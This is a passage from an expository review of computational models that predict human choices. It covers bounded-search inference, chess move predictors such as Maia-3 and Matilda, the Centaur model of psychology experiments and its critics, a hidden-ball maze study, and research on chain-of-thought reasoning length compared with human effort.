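Models of imperfect decisions usually assume that people find the best option and then add random errors. If the errors are equally large everywhere, such a model expects people to miss a loss ten moves ahead as often as an equal loss two moves ahead. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas replace the errors with an algorithm that improves its answer step by step and may stop early. The budget is the number of steps it takes before stopping. Nobody observes the budget, so the model considers every possible one:

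probability of a choice = Σ (probability of a budget × probability of the choice when the algorithm stops there)

Suppose a player who searches five steps falls for a certain kind of trap 90% of the time, and one who searches 50 steps does so 10% of the time. The model starts by treating the two budgets as equally likely for a player, who then avoids three out of four such traps. The probability of that particular sequence of results is 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 with the small budget and 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 with the large one, so the large budget is now 81 times as likely. The model can then predict that the player will avoid other traps that a 50-step search would reveal, and fall for some that take 500 steps to find.

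The researchers tested such models on three tasks: inferring where people were going from the routes they took, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The models did as well as or better than models with random errors. The inferred budgets correlated with measures of players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that the budgets reflect something real about the people.

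A budget is harder to interpret as an amount of thought. As with planning depth in four-in-a-row, the model may infer a long search when a player recognises a trap at a glance. The researchers also choose the algorithm, which determines the order in which the model considers options. Even when the inferred budget predicts a player's moves well, the algorithm's steps may differ from the player's.

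### Players rated above 2800

Search helped the first Maia networks more when the players were higher rated, so the strongest players are the best place to look for a larger benefit. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studies games by players rated above 2500, including some grandmasters. Matilda takes the 16 moves that a medium-sized Maia-3 considers most likely, and Stockfish searches each to a depth of 14. A small additional network then uses Stockfish's scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The player's move is almost always among the 16, even for players rated above 3000 (99.7% of the time).

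In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and lowered the loss by 18.5%. The loss fell by 4.2% for players rated 2800 to 2900, and by less than half a percent for those rated 2700 to 2800. To find out how much the search contributed, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores lowered the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000.

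Matilda had no search results for ordinary blitz games by players rated below 2800, because Stockfish had not analysed them, so its results don't establish that search starts to matter at that rating. It did have search results for slower games by players rated 2700 to 2800, and there the loss fell by 6.8%, although some of this may be because Maia-3 was not trained on slower games. Carlson did not try search for players rated below 2500.

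A similar experiment with Go did include weaker players. Search lowered the loss by about 2% for professionals and made almost no difference for strong amateurs. Professionals usually have more time per move than amateurs playing online, so the difference may be due partly to time rather than skill.

In chess, the benefit of search scores depended on whether the player chose Stockfish's top move. Among players rated above 2800, the scores lowered the loss by 41% when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake and the player found Stockfish's top move. When players chose another move, the scores increased the loss by about 4%. Carlson takes the 41% reduction as evidence that experts calculate. To some extent, though, this pattern is bound to appear, because any hint that points to Stockfish's move will improve predictions when the player chooses it and worsen them otherwise. The evidence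 for calculation is that the gains outweigh the losses for very strong players.

Cheating could produce the same pattern, since a player who secretly consults an engine will often play the move it ranks first. Known engine accounts and cheaters made up most of the raw data above 3000. Carlson removed them, but some cheaters may have gone undetected. The Go results make cheating a less likely explanation, since search helped about as much with professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs were available, as with games from 2025.

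Matilda can use the results of a good search to improve its forecasts without copying how experts choose what to think about. Carlson repeated the chess experiment with Leela in place of Stockfish. The two engines examine moves in very different ways, but at ratings below 3000 they helped almost equally, lowering the loss by 2.5% and 2.3% at 2800 to 2900, and by 5.1% each at 2900 to 3000. Matilda also receives only each move's score and rank, not the line of play that led to them. The search results help because experts often reach the right answer. Similarly, a program can predict a person's answer to a multiplication problem without using the person's method.

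### Looking ahead inside the network

Maia-3 counts as a program without search because nothing outside the network tries out moves, but the network might still look ahead during its forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines this possibility in Leela's network, with the external search removed. The researchers used puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. In one test, they replaced the network's internal values for a square and measured how this changed its choice of move. The effect was unusually large for squares that pieces would move to later in the solution, so the network seems to use information about future moves when choosing the current one.

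The study follows only one line of play and doesn't test whether the network compares several lines, which would be closer to a search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

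A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that learned habits override the look-ahead. This is a fault in a program meant to win, but it could be useful in one meant to predict people, because if most players miss a refutation, a network that has found it should still predict their mistake.

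All three studies concern Leela, which learned to win games, and it isn't clear whether Maia-3 looks ahead in the same way. Monroe and colleagues searched Maia-3 for internal features with a recognisable meaning and found many that correspond to patterns such as forks and pins. This is evidence that Maia-3 recognises patterns, but it doesn't rule out look-ahead. They leave the question of how the network supports planning to later work.

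A useful experiment would be to run the tests used on Leela on Maia-3, first with the player's rating set to 1100 and then with it set to 2500. If the network reproduces the players' thinking, it should represent the short, faulty line that a weak player probably sees when the rating is 1100, and the refutation when it is 2500. If it represents the refutation at both ratings and only its forecast changes, it predicts the weak player's mistake without reproducing the thinking behind it.

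Until someone does this, at least two explanations for Allie's small gain from search remain possible. Players with a few minutes for a whole game may rely so much on quick recognition that they do little search for a program to model, or Allie's network may already do most of the useful looking ahead.

### What the extra computation buys

With fifty rollouts, the network evaluates about 50 positions instead of one. In the experiments by Jacob, Wu and colleagues, this raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when predicting the moves of players rated 1900. If a correct forecast is worth 100 units, the search is worthwhile only if the computation for each extra evaluation is worth less than about 0.022 units. For players rated 1100, the limit is about 0.004 units.

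For most players, enlarging the network seems to improve predictions more than search does for the computation used. The largest Maia-3 has about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needs very roughly 16 times as much computation per forecast, but it scores 1.7 points higher over the whole test set. This comparison with search leaves out the computation for training and involves different networks and positions. Still, it suggests that a predictor of ordinary players does better if the work goes into the network in advance (amortisation) than if it searches for each forecast.

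A predictor that searches can save much of the computation by choosing when to search. Carlson fitted a simple formula that uses Maia-3's probabilities, the rating, the clock and the stage of the game to estimate, before any search, how much a search would improve a forecast. With half the computation of searching every position, the formula obtained 82% of the benefit, while choosing positions at random obtained 51%. The formula was fitted to how much search helped the predictor, not to when people stop to think.

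Search made the predictions of Maia's networks worse when it gave little weight to human habits, and slightly better when it gave them more. This is the clearest sign that a person's selection of moves matters, since a program that searches predicts better when it stays near the moves people would consider. None of these programs reproduces the order in which a particular player examined moves, because game records don't contain it. The comparisons therefore can't show how much copying that order exactly would improve predictions. They do show that the most accurate program so far for players of ordinary strength uses no explicit search.

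Most of these results come from games where players have only seconds per move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues found some evidence that search improves forecasts more when players have longer to think, and Matilda's gains were also larger in slower games. Games with an hour or more per player would be a better test, but Lichess has few of them, so Kumar S left slow games out of Otter's training.

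## Centaur and a hidden-ball maze: matching people's choices with and without their limits

Centaur is meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that researchers can describe in words, whereas chess programs that predict human moves cover a single game. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by further training an existing language model on records of psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

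### One model for 160 experiments

The records, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as memory, gambling, learning and planning. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then, round by round, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened. Centaur receives the text up to a choice and assigns a probability to each possible response.

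The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They left the original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new, adjustable ones. Training took one pass through the data, which lasted about five days on one graphics processor. Only the human choices counted towards the loss, so training did not reward Centaur for predicting the rest of the text.

For the main test, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 specialised models, each built for certain kinds of experiment. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the average loss (here with natural logarithms) and, in brackets, the probability a model would have to give every actual choice to get the same loss.

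| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New subject | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a treasure hunt. The new structure added a third option to a task in which people learn which of two options pays better. The specialised model kept the settings it had learned with two options and did little better with three than guessing, which would give 33%. The new subject was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test.

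Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, but the full results in their preprint, *Centaur* (2024), show two exceptions. In one, on judgements of grammar, the model that beat Centaur is a table that gives each response a probability based only on the round number. It contains nothing about grammar, so comparing Centaur with a "specialised model" doesn't always mean comparing it with a theory of how people think.

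Centaur also helped predict how long people took to respond. Responses tend to be slower when the choice is more uncertain, so the researchers used each model's uncertainty to predict nearly four million response times. Regressions based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. These figures include variation that the regressions attribute to differences between groups in the data, so not all of the 87% comes from Centaur. Uncertainty also doesn't measure how many mental steps someone took, because a person may be unsure after one quick look or after a long comparison.

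In a further test, Centaur's internal values predicted brain scans of 94 people playing a treasure hunt better than Llama's did. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. The researchers therefore suggest that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this result. For people only reading sentences, the additional training improved the correlation by just 0.007.

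### Where the advantage comes from

Centaur has an advantage that has little to do with psychology. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input includes everything the person has done so far in the experiment. If someone has chosen a smaller reward today over a larger one later twenty times in a row, Centaur can predict that they will do so again, but a model with one level of patience for all participants can't adjust to this person. In the experiment on these choices, the losses in the preprint correspond to a probability of 65% for the choices people made under Centaur and 52% under the specialised model.

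In a more direct test in the preprint, Binz and colleagues estimated the limit on how well anyone could predict a choice from the problem alone, both for this experiment and for another on gambles. Centaur exceeded this limit when it received the earlier choices. When it predicted each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the limit.

Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when its input contained no task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

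Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with three altered versions of the input on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With everything removed except the list of choices, it beat them on two. The third version included a false instruction to always answer "J". Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four, although a system following the instruction would have answered "J" every time. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand instructions.

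The false instruction is a weaker test than it seems, because a forecaster can understand it perfectly and still be right to ignore it. If the instruction says to press J but the person pressed F in half of the last sixty rounds, a good forecaster should expect them to keep pressing F about half the time. The test would be fairer on the first choice, before the forecaster has seen whether the person obeys.

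Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of Liu and Ding's altered versions, so in at least those four tasks it used more than past choices. This counts against the most extreme version of the shortcut claim, that past choices alone contain everything that helps predict the next one. A weaker version is that Centaur finds its answer from the regular layout of the text without using what the statements mean. The two earlier critiques covered only four experiments each and did not separate content from layout, so *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests this version in 32 experiments. It divides the input into instructions, what the person sees, the results of earlier choices, and the choices themselves.

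### Completing a record and producing one

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these critics. In their original paper, though, they accept that predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is a limited test, so they also had Centaur play whole sessions with its own earlier choices as input.

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two options and switches ten times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right about 90% of the time, because after each switch it is given the new choice and predicts that one next. If the same program has to play by itself, it never switches, even if its option stops giving rewards.

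In one such test, people choose repeatedly between two options and have to decide when to try the one they know less about. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. But people also explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur struggled to reproduce this effect. In another task, the better option became the worse one partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. Centaur still predicted real people's next choices well on tasks from its training.

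The same study tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. People sort cards by a rule they must discover from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning. Some people keep using the old rule, while others lose track of the right one. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) imagines an observer who compares what Centaur does in any two of the 160 experiments and always finds the same task, which is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. Centaur does not try to remember digits or find treasure, as the participant does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that a system without mechanisms we can describe in cognitive terms may lead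 to a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition.

This objection matters less for a predictor than for a theory. Binz and colleagues leave the work of turning Centaur into a theory to future research, but they give an example of how Centaur could help. People in one experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. A language model generated a rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties using the best expert's opinion. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower scores mean a better fit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two considerations, fitted to each person, scored 71.7. A short formula could therefore match Centaur in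 this experiment once it was allowed to differ between people.

A predictor without human limits may also respond in ways no person would. *Centaur: A model without a theory* says Centaur lacks the most basic constraints on human thought and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

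In experiments on memory for digits, for example, Centaur predicts people's answers much better than its rival in the preprint, with a loss of 0.55 compared with 0.94. But nothing in its design makes it lose the fifteenth digit of a list, which remains in its input. It can learn how often people fail on the lists in its training data without having the limit that makes them fail. If a new experiment changes how that limit affects people, the learned pattern may no longer apply.

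### What Centaur does when people plan

Of the planning tasks, Binz and colleagues examine the two-step task, the treasure hunt with spaceships, most closely. A person picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and the person then looks for treasure there. The unusual flights separate planners from people who act from habit, as the unusual results did in the picture task that Keramati and colleagues used.

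In this task, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than a specialised model that combines planning and habit, with a loss of 0.50 compared with 0.60. When Centaur played by itself, some of its sessions looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's do.

This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. A planner's tendency to repeat or switch after each kind of round fits in a small table:

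| Last round | Usual flight | Unusual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure | Repeat | Switch |
| No treasure | Switch | Repeat |

A system could learn these four entries from the records and apply them without working out where either ship will go. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the general concern that hidden regularities in the training data contribute to Centaur's apparent success. The magic-carpet version doesn't remove this concern, because it changes the words of the story but not the table.

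A better test would be to tell people between two rounds that the ships have swapped their usual planets. A planner who has just found treasure on a ship's usual planet should now switch ships, while a system that applies the old table would predict the same choice again. A forecaster that uses the announcement to work out the new destinations would predict the switch.

The preprint also gives results for other tasks that involve several steps or choices about information. Centaur had a lower loss than Llama in an experiment with a virtual subway network (1.13 compared with 1.53) and in one where people reveal tiles (1.87 compared with 2.74). The tile experiment is especially relevant because choosing a tile means choosing what to find out. But the researchers had no specialised model for either task, so the results show that training on human choices helped, but not whether Centaur predicts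 people's search better than a theory of search would.

Centaur also doesn't save computation on each forecast. Binz and colleagues report that it takes about 30 minutes to simulate a typical session of the two-step task, which the average participant finishes in about 20. Its efficiency comes from covering many experiments with one model, so researchers don't have to work out a new theory for each.

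### Following a ball that people cannot see

Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, took nearly the opposite approach. They identified limits on people's thinking in a single task, then trained networks with some or all of those limits, without using human choices as training data.

In the task, a ball enters an H-shaped maze from above and becomes invisible. It goes left or right along the crossbar, then up or down to one of four exits. People hear a click when the ball enters the crossbar, another when it turns up or down, and a third when it reaches the exit. They can see each arm's length and know that the ball's speed is constant, so they can work out its path from the two intervals between the clicks.

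The ideal method compares all four paths with both intervals at once. In MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025), Mehrdad Jazayeri, the study's senior author, compares this to having four conversations at a time. In hierarchical reasoning, which is simpler, a person uses the first interval to choose left or right, then considers only the two exits on that side. In counterfactual reasoning, if neither exit fits the second interval well, the person goes back and asks what would follow if the ball had gone the other way.

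Suppose the ball would take 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right half. A person judges the first interval to be 0.58 seconds and chooses left. They then judge the second interval to be 0.88 seconds. Both exits on the left are 0.625 seconds away, while one exit on the right is 0.875 seconds away. If errors in judging time are typically 15% of the interval, that exit on the right is about 11 times as likely as either exit on the left. Someone who reasons only hierarchically still answers left, while someone who goes back to reconsider the first choice finds the better answer.

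Ramadan and colleagues measured each person's timing errors in a separate task and used them to predict choices under four strategies. For 47 people recruited online, the model that starts hierarchically and sometimes goes back fitted best on average. This model had an extra parameter for memory errors, but the researchers tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. The eye movements of four other people were consistent with this account. These people often looked left or right early on, and they were more likely to switch sides later if they had first looked towards the wrong one.

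Three further experiments examined the limits behind this behaviour. When 42 people had to follow four invisible balls at once, they did worse than their timing errors alone would explain, which suggests that they could not process all the paths in parallel. In the second, 43 people sometimes saw the maze only after the clicks, so they had to recall the intervals, and their judgements became less accurate.

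The third experiment comes closest to measuring meta-level control. The same people saw half the maze, heard the clicks, and could then either answer or reveal the other half. When the correct exit was in the hidden half, people who had done better at recalling intervals revealed that half more often. People seem to have reconsidered more when it was more likely to help them. The relationship was moderate, accounting for about 17.5% of the variation between people.

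This is compatible with shallow control. In the researchers' model, a poor fit between the second interval and the exits under consideration triggers the second look, and noticing a poor fit requires no search. People also received feedback in hundreds of rounds, so they could have learned how much to trust their memory without calculating the value of going back each time.

### Networks with and without the limits

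The researchers trained small recurrent networks with 128 units on the same maze. The networks received the six arm lengths and the two intervals, with timing errors of 15%. Some networks could use information about all the exits at once, while others first had to choose left or right and then received information mainly about that side.

The researchers also varied whether training rewarded the exit the ball had actually taken or the exit that best fitted the network's own inexact measurements. In some versions, the timing information became less reliable each time the network reconsidered, as a person's memory does. The researchers trained 50 networks of each of six versions and compared the networks' choices with the four strategies.

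| Network | Strategy its choices most resembled |
|---|---|
| Can use all exits at once | Ideal comparison of all paths |
| One side at a time, trained on the actual exit | Hierarchical only |
| One side at a time, trained on the best-fitting exit | Ideal comparison of all paths |
| The same, with less reliable information after each reconsideration | Hierarchical, sometimes going back |

Only the last version behaved like people. It went back more often when the two halves of the crossbar were similar in length, which is when the first choice is least certain. The human pattern appeared at intermediate levels of memory error. With very little error, going back had almost no downside and the network's choices matched the ideal ones. With a lot, it rarely went back and its choices became purely hierarchical.

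The network's hierarchical reasoning is less surprising than the rest of this result, because making it choose a side first more or less forces it to reason that way. Its decision to go back is more informative, since it learned when to do so in training. This supports the idea that people's limits shape which possibilities they consider. The experiment doesn't show that people's brains use the same computations, and Ramadan and colleagues accept that an untested mixture of strategies might fit people better.

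### Changing which thoughts are useful

Researchers could also train a network with no human limits on thousands of people's answers to this maze, until it predicted their mistakes as well as the limited network did. As long as the mazes stayed the same, researchers might not be able to tell from the two networks' answers which one considered one side at a time.

A maze would be useless for telling the strategies apart if the halves of the crossbar differed greatly in length, because the first choice would usually be right and people who never go back would give mostly the same answers as people who do. If the halves are equally long, the first interval gives no information about the side, so someone who never goes back picks the right side only half the time, while someone who does go back can do better.

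To find out whether a predictor has learned how people select their thoughts, researchers should change the task so that people select differently. For example, they could let people replay the clicks as often as they like. Going back would no longer depend on memory, so people should do it more often and choose the correct exit more often. Researchers could predict these changes by removing the memory error from the limited network and retraining it. A predictor fitted only to choices in the original maze would probably keep predicting the old mistakes.

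A system like Centaur adjusts to the record it receives, so the timing of the test matters. After fifty rounds with replay, it could detect that people had become more accurate without having predicted the change. Researchers should therefore score its predictions for the first few rounds, or have it generate a whole session by itself.

Centaur might pass, because Llama's original training text contains a lot about memory, and Centaur could have learned from it that people make fewer mistakes when they can listen again. It would then have information about how a human limit affects people's choices, without having the limit itself. Failing would show that it lacked this information, although it could still accurately predict people's choices in the mazes it was trained on.

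Tasks that record the search allow a stricter test. In the click-to-reveal task, researchers could train a predictor on webs with large numbers near the start and test it on webs with large numbers at the end. They could score its forecasts of both the circles people open and the route they finally take.

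## Language models that write out their steps

Centaur predicts each choice in a single forward pass, without writing anything first. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a network with a fixed number of layers, each of which works only on results from the layers below it. The longest chain of dependent calculations in one pass is therefore the same for easy and hard questions, whereas a person can take more steps on a hard one.

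A language model can take more steps too if it writes a chain of thought before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, which starts again at the lowest layer. By Yudkowsky's loose estimate of 200 serial steps per pass, a model that writes 50 tokens can take about 10,000 steps in sequence. But the written token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits. The model can therefore do a long calculation this way only if it can split the work into pieces whose results fit into a few words.

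### What a chain of thought adds in theory

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes a series of swaps between cups. A person follows the ball in their mind, one swap at a time. A model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass only has to make one small update. If it writes nothing down, it has to work out the final position from the whole list within its fixed number of layers.

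Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the writing adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their result is

problems a Turing machine solves in t steps ⊆ problems a transformer solves with t written tokens ⊆ problems a Turing machine solves in t² + n² steps

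where n is the length of the input and ⊆ means "are all among". The number of tokens a transformer needs depends on the kind of problem:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Not every problem of the cup-and-ball kind |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists between two places on any map of one-way streets |
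| About n | Every problem of the cup-and-ball kind |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of n |

For an input of a million tokens, log n is only about 20, so writing that many words hardly helps with a long serial problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, adds that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

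The limits in the first two rows rest on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. They also assume that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens. This form gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest, and it can't look up the current token. The positive results also assume a slightly more general way of rescaling the network's internal values than usual. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

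The theorem concerns inputs of every length, so it doesn't say how many swaps a particular model can follow before it fails. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give an example of how early failure could come. They asked models for the value of

(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x

at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and Claude never got it right when they answered at once. Instructing models to work step by step improves their results considerably. Xiang and colleagues expect larger models to fit more of this reasoning into a single pass, so the length at which writing becomes necessary should grow with the model.

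A model that predicts where a careful person will say a ball is after a list of swaps has to follow the swaps too, and writing out its steps lets it follow a longer list. It doesn't have to choose among steps, because the list fixes their order. In planning or mathematical proof, a model still has to choose its steps, even if it has room to write a thousand of them.

### What published solutions leave out

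A model could learn this selection from human text, which is full of choices about what to consider. Xiang and colleagues argue that text about hard problems leaves out most of those choices. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns clockwise around one point of a set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting position of the line makes every point the pivot infinitely often.

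The answer is yes, and the proof takes only a few sentences. It starts with a line that divides the points roughly in half. The line keeps dividing them the same way as it turns, so in each direction it must coincide with the halving line for that direction. Every point lies on one of those halving lines. Yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem, according to Xiang and colleagues. Most tried standard tools, such as drawing the smallest convex polygon around the points, which didn't help. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings first. The published proof omits both the failures and the experiments, and its first step makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest.

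Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. The z's are the thoughts that led to the solution, including the dead ends. They call this hidden part the Meta Chain-of-Thought. In simple algebra the published steps are more or less the thoughts, so a model that imitates them learns how to find the answer. In the windmill problem it learns what a finished proof looks like.

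Filling the gap would lower a model's loss only slightly. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising at the start of a proof and only one works. A model that gives each of them a probability of 10% has a loss of 3.3 bits when the text reveals the choice. If the other 300 tokens add one bit each, the choice of approach accounts for about 1% of the total loss, although it may be most of the difficulty. When the model writes its own proof, it starts on an approach that doesn't work nine times out of ten, and its training texts contain few proofs in which the writer gave up halfway and started again.

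An experiment by Xiang and colleagues fits this picture. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on written solutions to mathematics problems. When the model gave its single most likely solution, its accuracy rose during training from about 20% to 40%. When it could try each problem 64 times, at least one attempt was right for nearly 85% of the problems. Imitation had put many correct solutions within the model's reach without making it choose them. (Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds requires someone who can recognise the right answer, so the 85% isn't a level the model could reach alone.)

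Xiang and colleagues also point to the lengths of solutions to a set of competition problems. Ordinary language models wrote solutions about as long as the published human ones at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems and far more on the harder ones, where its lead in accuracy also grew. The researchers suggest that o1 was writing out a search that published solutions omit. That is plausible, but the extra length could also be repetition. And because the human texts are finished solutions, the comparison doesn't show whether o1 did more work than the people who found them.

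### Learning control from reward

Developers can train a model to choose its steps without showing it how people choose theirs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. The neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that "the models explore the problem space themselves".

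Xiang and colleagues describe a simple related method, which retrains the model only on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Suppose a model abandons its first approach in 20% of attempts, and these succeed half the time, compared with 30% for the others. Attempts that changed approach then make up 29% of the successful ones. If the retrained model changes approach at that rate, and the success rates stay the same, the share among successful attempts rises to 41% in the next round. Nobody has labelled the moments at which the model should change approach. The network that imagined routes through a maze learned when to do so in much the same way.

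The model starts from human text, where people sometimes write "wait" or "let me check". Reinforcement learning can make these habits more common and combine them in ways no person would, but it needs some attempts that succeed. If a model never tries the halving line in the windmill problem, this training can't make that choice more common.

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves out half of the value of computation, because extra tokens don't lower the reward. Oh and Gobet describe a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that includes the cost. Its reward for a piece of reasoning is

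reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning / probability without it) − γ × number of tokens

where γ is the charge per token. If γ is 0.001 and the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, it is worth writing as long as it takes fewer than about 1,390 tokens. If it raises the probability from 90% to 99%, it is worth at most 95. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

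A model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model that has learned control doesn't seem to acquire that control fully. Developers often use this form of distillation to make cheaper models. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how closely the length of models' reasoning follows the time people take over the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the models distilled from it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and size may explain part of it, since distilled models are usually smaller than the models they imitate. Still, the distilled models did not reproduce DeepSeek-R1's way of dividing its effort, even though its written reasoning, unlike published proofs, contains the false starts.

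### Problems that take longer for both

De Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that models write longer reasoning for problems that take people longer to solve. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, they compared people's response times with the number of tokens a model wrote before answering the same problems. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning and the published one seven, from simple arithmetic to puzzles in which people infer how one coloured grid changes into another. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

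Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between tokens and time averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem. Across kinds it was 0.97, though this figure rests on only seven averages. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the kind of problem.

Some of the match could come from the length of the question, since a long question takes longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests this with problems about finding the best explanation for an observation. Question length correlated strongly with people's times, at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for question length, the reasoning length of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still tracked people's times.

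Hu and Wang looked at finer differences within arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version of it wrote more when a problem had a third number, more digits or a carry, or involved subtraction. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People took reliably longer on problems with carries when the numbers were shown as digits, but not when they were written as words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A general habit of wordiness would not easily explain this.

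In their main experiment, Hu and Wang set the models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high and found that the match with people hardly changed. But the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, and in arithmetic it made practically no difference. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only imposes an upper limit. The results are consistent with this, but they can't show how well a model would match people if it reasoned much less.

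All these comparisons give one number per problem. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any method, so two systems can agree on which problems take longer and still choose different steps. For example, one traveller could compare three towns closely while another works through the guidebook from A to Z. Both might take ten minutes to plan a weekend away and an hour to plan a fortnight, but a predictor that copied one of them would be wrong about nearly every thought the other had.

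### When people give up and models continue

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates how much work a problem gets from how a person or model distributes that work across attempts. Wang reanalysed the human and model data behind the seven-task study, starting with 4,091 human attempts at 400 of the grid puzzles. Across puzzles, the length of the models' reasoning correlated only weakly with the time people spent, at 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared attempts at the same puzzle, so that differences in difficulty between puzzles could not explain the result.

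People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Among people who failed, the quickest quarter made a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter made 79, so some people gave up early while others worked hard and still got it wrong.

The pattern was similar in a set of intuitive reasoning problems, where the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than their successful ones. It was less clear in a task about relations between things. When Wang analysed people and models separately, both took longer when they succeeded, but when he analysed them together on the problems they shared, the models' failures were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors in this task, too few to settle the matter.

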